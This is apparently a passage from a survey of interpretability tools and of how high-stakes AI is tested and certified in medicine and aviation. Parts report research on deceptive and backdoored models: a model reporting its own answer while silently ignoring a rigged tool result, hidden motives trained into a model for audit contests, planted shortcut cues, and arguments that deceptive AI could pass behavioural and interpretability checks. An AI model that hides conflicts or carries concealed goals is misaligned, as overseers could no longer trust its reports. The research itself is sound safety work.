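Smith and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoders with their probes. No single feature could identify the harmful requests, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded useful information. The team had hoped that a few meaningful features would carry over to new data better than a probe that can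 use every activation. These results, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The comparison somewhat favours probes because they are trained using the correct answers. The autoencoders also led the team to the formatting differences, which it had not been looking for, although the team thinks it could have found them by other means.

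### Tracing a guess inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of active features does not show which ones caused the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features activate or suppress one another between a prompt and an answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024.

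The researchers first trained a replacement model, which replaced many of the original model's units with 30 million features that people can more easily interpret. For each prompt, they added error terms to correct for differences from the original model and copied its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They then calculated each feature's effect on later features and on the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting graph cannot explain the error terms or how the original model produced its attention patterns.

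The graph describes a replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers strengthen or weaken the features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

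The researchers used the same method to study hallucination. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. For Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and allowed the model to answer "Basketball".

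This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named the paper that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the features.

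| Question | Usual response | Change | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
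| A paper by Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Weaken "known answer" substantially | Declines |

Four of the five results fit the hypothesis. The exception is the attempt to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Still, they changed a suspected cause and the model began or stopped guessing, which is stronger evidence than a plausible label on a feature.

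The researchers judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those graphs leave out most of what happens in the model. An engineer who needs to explain a specific failure would often get no usable answer.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in sentences. Each consists of two language models. The first turns a layer's activations h into a short text, and the second produces a reconstruction h′ from that text alone. Training rewards both models for minimising the average of |h − h′|², the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations.

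This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To start the models off with readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of the passages that had produced the activations. The method explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations at that stage, and 60–80% after the full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the information was in their meaning, not in a hidden code.

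Anthropic also used the method on a puzzle other than the stray Russian answers in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was given an arithmetic problem and a calculating tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph also gave evidence of the early calculation. The descriptions referred to deception only where the model wrote the answer, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that it had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

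Anthropic also ran a contest in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The developers had deliberately trained this motive into the model. Without access to the training data, auditors found it in only 12–15% of attempts with the new method, compared with under 3% with other tools.

The descriptions often contain invented details. According to one, a prompt about a rhyme included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The share of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. False statements about the prompt are easy to catch, unlike those about the model's reasoning.

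*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that a description can get a good reconstruction score and still include a false sentence, because the rest of the text may contain enough true material to rebuild most of the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this score with the Dallas experiment, which tested directly whether a feature played the role that the explanation gave it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a direct test, using a poem. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to alter the model. The model's planned rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

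Later work improved the method but also confirmed that reconstruction is an imperfect goal. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they continued training for reconstruction alone, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing some things, such as the method behind a mathematical answer.

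Cost is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating 5 million.

### Do these tools beat simpler methods?

An engineer can also study a network by asking it questions and changing its inputs, so a tool for looking inside is useful only if it provides information that these methods don't. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each rule used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. Another model, GPT-5.1, then had to work out the rule from ten decisions and the output of one tool.

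When the models explained their decisions truthfully, asking for those explanations helped predict new decisions at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient methods made the predictions 3–5 percentage points more accurate. Sparse autoencoders and the tracing method behind attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. The gradients showed which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly showed which facts were present. The models were small and followed simple rules, which should have made the task easier than a real audit.

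Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 described a short function named randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It misdescribed the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the model misdescribed the range in only 1 of 30 attempts.

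The team collected 1,294 claims about whether such an edit would change Gemma 3's behaviour, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them from the conversation alone or with a tool for examining Gemma's internals. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None improved the predictions, with changes in AUC between −0.012 and +0.004 across settings.

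The tools' output usually included both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural language descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. This helps explain why such tools are better at finding planted motives. A planted motive shows up as a subject that the prompt gives no reason to expect, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt, among many other details.

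Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools change activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were meant to predict. Their finding therefore weakens the case for inferring causes from reading activations alone, but it doesn't count against the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They also questioned how much the published audits had depended on the tool. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained, including the stray Russian answers and the ignored calculator. In every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, picking the right explanation from several plausible ones seems harder than coming up with them.

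### Using a cause to find new failures

If the known-name mechanism is right, Claude 3.5 Haiku should invent answers most often when a question combines a familiar name with an obscure fact. A general test may include few questions of this kind. If the model invents answers to 40% of them, a tester who knows the mechanism could write 1,000 more and expect about 400 invented answers. This is importance sampling, using the internal evidence to choose where to sample. Lindsey and colleagues did not run such a test, so it is not known how often the mechanism causes hallucinations.

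The randomNum case shows how to test such a prediction. If names that suggest a range cause the error, then "upper" and "lower" should cause it too, while "multiplier" and "offset" should not. Karvonen and colleagues tried both pairs, and the model behaved as predicted. They found this cause by editing prompts, without any tool for looking inside the model. A complete investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars.

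Internal tools are more useful when no edit can isolate the cause, such as when a model may have suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. It is also hardest to check whether the tool is right in those cases. Finding one cause does not rule out others. An engineer could repair the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and still not know what produces its answers to the roughly three quarters of prompts that the graphs did not satisfactorily explain.

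## How are networks tested and approved where failure can kill?

A hospital can run a randomised trial to find out whether a network helps patients, without knowing how the network works. The trial assigns patients at random to care with or without the network, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If one group does clearly better, the likely cause is the network and the way staff use it. Few medical networks have been through such a trial, and air crashes are too rare for a trial to compare crash rates, so regulators mostly depend on other evidence.

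### A trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's screening X-rays. The MASAI trial tested whether a network could reduce that work without putting women at risk. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial network scored the AI group's X-rays from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read X-rays scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

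According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI cut the reading workload by 44% and led to 29% more detected cancers. Some of the additional cancers may grow too slowly to cause harm, so finding more doesn't prove that screening has improved. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are typically more aggressive. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

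| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard double reading, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method only just passed, since the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the AusDoc headline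 overstates what the trial showed.

The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and about 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI-supported group. The rest of the additional cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, or ones that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would be needed to find out.

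Unlike a held-out test, the trial measured the network and its users together, in an ordinary screening programme. But a radiologist read every X-ray, so the result doesn't justify letting the network clear women by itself. The final result came nearly five years after the first woman joined, and a hospital that buys the software now may get a newer version than the one tested.

### What the FDA asks for

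The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI devices through its 510(k) route. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which doesn't necessarily require a clinical trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that the older device may also lack good clinical evidence, so this lack of evidence can pass from one generation of devices to the next.

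Researchers examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. The researchers found the trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they probably missed some. Even if they missed nine out of ten devices with trials, about three quarters of all the devices would still have no registered trial.

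A device without a trial may still have had other tests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers reported a study of clinical performance for 505 of them, stated that they had done none for 218, and didn't say for the rest. Only 12 of the studies were randomised, and at least 193 used existing records.

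Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Of the recalled devices, 30% had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. This is weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the recalled devices were also more likely to include hardware (67% compared with 24%), and the fault may have been in the hardware.

The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

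Retraining a network creates another problem because the FDA has not reviewed the new version. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets makers submit a plan for later changes with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

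For example, the maker of a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it for a new scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many pneumonia cases in a fixed set of images as the old one did. That rule would allow the new version to miss 20 patients whom the old one caught, as long as it caught 20 others whom the old one missed. A stricter plan would also limit the number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

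The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on what an application for an AI device should contain. The agency put the final version on the B-list of its agenda for the 2026 fiscal year, below its main priorities.

### Why aviation rules do not fit learned weights

Aviation regulators assign each function on an aircraft a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence they require. For software, much of that evidence shows traceability from the code back to the aircraft's requirements. Engineers derive each system's requirements from the aircraft's, each program's requirements from its system's, and the code from the program's. An inspector can point to any line, such as "if height < 500, sound the warning", and ask which requirement it serves.

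The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that learning breaks these links. Engineers can still write a requirement for the network as a whole, but they can't derive the thousands of weights from it or explain what each weight is for. They also struggle with a standard part of safety analysis, listing the ways the network might fail.

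A second check, structural coverage, measures how much of the code the tests have run. A program with an "if" needs at least two tests, one for each branch, and the check identifies any code that no test reaches. But a network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, although it reveals almost nothing about other inputs.

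### What aviation regulators want instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to begin with an operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which the network must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain also guides the choice of data. A network that finds runways in camera images might have a domain with five ranges of visibility, four positions of the sun, three kinds of runway surface and three kinds of weather, which makes 180 combinations. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination would take 300 separate approaches without a failure, or 54,000 in total.

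EASA calls the evidence about training "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs and on slightly altered ones. They check the labels, test on independent data and record which data and settings produced each version. They also retest the network on the aircraft's computer, because its arithmetic may differ slightly from the training computer's.

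One of EASA's objectives is a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new data. Proofs alone seldom give a reliable limit, so developers usually need extensive testing as well. EASA also wants explanations that suit engineers and pilots, and extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B.

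The FAA has worked from individual projects, including a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is a level D function because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet its existing rules. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can calculate what the answer should be, which should make the network easier to check than a pedestrian detector.

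A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing a standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that both regulators could accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and would prefer measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much a small change in the input alters the output. The objection has some force, because the same training process can often produce different networks, and records of the process can't show which one ended up on the aircraft.

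### A monitor and a simple backup

Engineers can also limit the harm a network does when it fails. In run-time assurance, a conventional program monitors the network and switches to a simpler backup if something looks wrong. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this method, along with planning for what the aircraft should do after a failure.

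For example, a network might use a camera to keep a landing aircraft in line with the runway. The monitor could compare the aircraft's position with satellite navigation, and a conventional autopilot could abort the landing if the aircraft drifts too far to one side. Both programs can be short enough for engineers to trace every line.

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the backup always works, an error gets through once in 10 million hours. Showing that by testing the whole system would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take about 30,000 hours for the network, and the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 dangerous errors without missing any. A simulator could supply those errors.

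This saving depends on the simulated errors resembling the real ones. The monitor also has to react in time, since an aircraft landing at 70 metres a second travels 35 metres in half a second. Some tasks have no simple check, because a short program that could reliably recognise a tumour, for example, would make the network unnecessary. EASA doesn't lower the assurance level for a network just because it is part of a larger system.

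### Rules still in draft

Most of the aviation documents are still proposals. The table draws on EASA (2026), EASA's announcement of its latest concept paper, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) and the current schedule in EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or works with them | Published as guidance in March 2024 |
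| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans, without detailed rules | Version I, 2024 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Networks trained on labelled examples and then fixed, up to level C | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026, after an earlier target of June |

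EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply its specifications to each area of aviation, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

The specifications respond to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, as Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* explains. These duties were due to apply from summer 2026. An amendment described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one reason for the delay was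 to give companies access to the technical standards before they have to comply.

### How the nuclear laboratories judge a model

The US nuclear laboratories have long had to judge computer models with only limited data to check them against. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024), by a Sandia researcher, explains that many national security problems have sparse data and require predictions outside the range of that data. An ordinary held-out test reveals little about such predictions.

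Acquesta separates three ideas that people often confuse. Credibility is the technical evidence behind a model, trustworthiness is a property of the model, and trust is the state of mind of the person relying on it, so people can trust a model that has no credible evidence behind it.

Sandia grades the evidence with a maturity model it developed for physics simulations. The required level rises with the consequences of a mistake and with how much the decision depends on the model's output. The table shows what each level requires for uncertainty.

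| Level | Typical use | Evidence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early studies with low consequences | Expert judgement only |
| 1 | Help with design | Estimates that don't separate chance variation from lack of knowledge |
| 2 | Support for a high-consequence decision | Separate estimates of the two, and some peer review |
| 3 | A high-consequence decision based on the model, such as certification | Comprehensive estimates with no significant assumptions, and independent peer review |

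For neural networks, Acquesta proposes similar grades for the data, the use of expert knowledge, the code, the explanations and the comparison with reality. The code is among the hardest to grade. Engineers check whether a simulation solves its equations correctly, but a network doesn't start from equations. A theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but not that training will find the right weights. Grading the explanations makes sense because many heatmap methods fail basic checks.

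Pacific Northwest National Laboratory puts more weight on explanation. Its *Decoding the "Black Box" of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) describes how the scientist Emily Mace searches thousands of signals for the few that might come from nuclear activity. Mace uses features such as the shape and timing of a pulse to rule out cosmic rays, electrical noise and radon. Real signals are so rare that a detector could miss them all and still have high accuracy.

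Mace's colleague Tom Grimes therefore wants engineers to design networks that ignore the background, then use explanation tools to check that they do. Changing the background and testing again would give stronger evidence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes maintaining nuclear weapons, published *Assured and robust…or bust* (2022), which acknowledges that opacity remains a problem and emphasises new methods of validation and verification.

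### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Trials, tests, proofs and monitoring each support a different part of the conclusion that a system is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument that combines their evidence. It starts with a claim about a particular use of the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. A good one also records the remaining doubts.

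Suppose a hospital wants to claim that AI-supported reading can safely replace double reading in its own breast screening. Part of its case might look like this.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method misses few extra cancers | A randomised trial compared it with double reading | MASAI's 95% interval excludes a rise of more than 18% in interval cancers | The accepted limit was 20%, so the margin is thin |
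| The trial result applies here | The hospital's patients and scanners are similar | A test on 5,000 of its own past screenings | These would include only about 40 cancers |
| Updates will not undo the result | Each new version must do as well as the last | The maker's change plan and test results | Nobody has run a trial of the new version |
| Staff would notice a decline | The hospital tracks its results every month | Monitoring records | Interval cancers can take two years to appear |

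The table shows the weak points. Even if the method caught all 40 cancers in the hospital's own test, it could still miss about 7% of cancers there. The hospital could test more past screenings, keep double reading for the first year, or limit its claim to the scanners used in the trial.

Researchers are trying similar arguments for more dangerous uses. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds one for a level A system that lines up an aircraft with the runway. Both EASA's initial policy and the draft standard exclude level A.

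The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and so tend to look for supporting evidence. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the fire hazard. Listing doubts helps only if somebody looks hard for them, so a regulator could give the job to an independent team and judge that team by the faults it finds.

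## Must a network be understood before it is trusted?

The example assurance case for breast screening relies on a trial, retests and monthly monitoring, and doesn't explain how the network reads an X-ray. Some researchers think no high-stakes decision should depend on a program nobody understands, while others think a good enough track record makes an explanation unnecessary. They disagree partly because they have different systems and failures in mind.

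### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for replacing opaque models instead of explaining them. The replacements would be interpretable by design, meaning limited to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score.

An explanation added afterwards is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if it matched the original on every input, it could replace the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. It can also match the original's answers while using different information. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS partly by using race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with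 race, so the imitation could have used race to match a score calculated without it.

Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of three-item forms.

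A program found the rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

This is a good argument against secret scores, but it has little bearing on neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its maker published it.

### Does clarity cost accuracy?

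Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults helped more than changing the method. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but readable models did just as well.

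Rudin also gives a general reason to expect some accurate models to be readable. Limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which is also the cause of underspecification. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. But this isn't guaranteed, and when the input is 150,000 pixel values, every accurate model may be complicated.

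For images, Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, such a network might match the head, throat and feathers with stored examples, then add up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they started from. People can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can see that two throats matched without knowing whether the network compared colour, texture or a blur in the background.

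No interpretable model writes text nearly as well as a leading language model, so using one for that task would mean accepting worse text. For other uses, Rudin proposes banning opaque models wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would at least show how much accuracy would be lost by switching in each case.

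Suppose an opaque network detects 900 of 1,000 cancers and a readable model detects 850. A hospital that chose the readable model would miss 50 more cancers, which is why some authors call a general preference for such models in medicine a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that doctors may prefer a readable system even if it is less accurate, and that designers should take this into account. If doctors acted on 90% of the readable model's correct alarms but only 80% of the network's, they would treat 765 patients using the readable model and 720 using the network. A trial that includes the doctors, as MASAI did, can measure this effect.

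### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Joel Dudley, a medical researcher, helped develop a network that predicts diseases from health records. He told Scientific American that the network's opacity mattered less if clinical trials could show it was safe, because "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has long been used to treat mood disorders, but its mechanism is still uncertain.

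Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials proved the theory wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial the people who took them got more cancer. On this view, an explanation of a network is also a theory, and trial results should count for more.

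Both sides cite a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. A readable model would show the rule, and doctors could correct it. Defenders of trials reply that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested. That is true, but reading the rule would have revealed the problem before any patient was at risk, while a trial of the new use might have revealed it only through deaths.

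The comparison with drugs has other limits. A drug stays the same after its trial, whereas developers often retrain networks. A pill also works in much the same way at another hospital, but a new scanner can change a network's answers.

### What doctors do with an explanation

A poor explanation may leave even doctors who want to understand a network worse off. Rudin describes a photograph of a husky whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first might think the network had a good reason for its answer. Shakhovska and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer look trustworthy just when the user most needs a warning.

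*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, responds to such criticism. It argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, make doctors and the system more accurate when they work together, and help doctors justify their decisions.

An experiment could settle much of this for a particular tool. Researchers could show doctors the same answers with or without explanations, and count separately how often they accept correct and incorrect ones. If explanations raise both rates equally, they make doctors more trusting without helping them spot errors. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) similarly treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or worsens the decisions doctors make with it.

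### Reliability without insight

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. They can often pursue that goal directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications, and compares a causal account of a network to people explaining their answers by describing how their neurons fired (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper).

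Direct checks work for harms that somebody has thought to measure, but they are less useful for finding shortcuts nobody suspects, such as a network's reliance on a mark in the corner of an X-ray.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) develops a related view called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, meaning that its outputs are right most of the time, even if nobody has traced how it produced that output. The evidence for reliability comes from the system's technical performance, the scientific practices used to build and maintain it, and the wider research community's assessment of it.

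Durán does not think a high test score is enough to justify trusting a network. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the network had found a real pattern in the original labels, but the pattern may have had nothing to do with criminality. Durán regards the network as unreliable despite its score, because researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully. Transparency would not have fixed this, because an exact account of how the network compared eyes and mouths would not make faces a sound basis for identifying criminals.

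The case shows that reliabilism can be stricter than a benchmark. But being right "most of the time" is far too low a standard when errors have serious consequences, and the theory's varied indicators do not give a failure rate. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) adds that some decisions need moral as well as factual justification. A prisoner refused parole because of a score can reasonably ask why, even if the score is usually right.

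### What good behaviour can hide

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that behaviour alone cannot rule out some dangers. He worries that language models might learn to deceive people. Such a model could behave well in every test, so he compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. He proposes something like a brain scan for models, which he expected to become reliable within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

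Shakhovska and colleagues give a mathematical version of the claim that behaviour is not enough to justify trust. Their proof, described earlier, uses two models that treat one input differently. That input stays at zero in the certification data, so no check based only on those data and the models' outputs can tell the models apart better than chance. The result also holds approximately if the input varies a little. In one test, conformal coverage differed by less than half a percentage point between the models.

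Checking a model's reasons, as the researchers recommend, can also fail. They planted a rare cue in the training messages for a simple text classifier, which learned it as a shortcut. Adding the cue to new messages raised the share it misclassified in the intended way from 28% to 88%. Meanwhile, its accuracy on matching test data rose from 73% to 89%. A measure of how far its reasons had changed rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which was a useful sign, but the classifier still passed because the paper's limit was 0.20. In a small language model, a planted phrase eventually changed the answer every time. The check on the model's explanations missed this because it used only text without the phrase.

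Checks on outputs and checks on explanations can both miss faults that appear only on inputs nobody tested. Interpretable models have an advantage here. In a simple weighted sum, an engineer can see a large weight on an input that stayed inactive during testing, without having to activate it. A deep network seldom has a single weight that reveals such a fault.

### Several imperfect checks

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) takes a position between the two sides. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that studying a model's internals was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, but now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than internal ones. To show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, researchers would have to know they had not missed one, and it is unclear whether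 understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

Nanda recommends combining methods that are likely to fail in different ways. If behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%, together they miss only 3% if their failures are independent, but up to 10% if they aren't. Engineers shouldn't assume independence, as the examples of backup computers and the planted phrase show.

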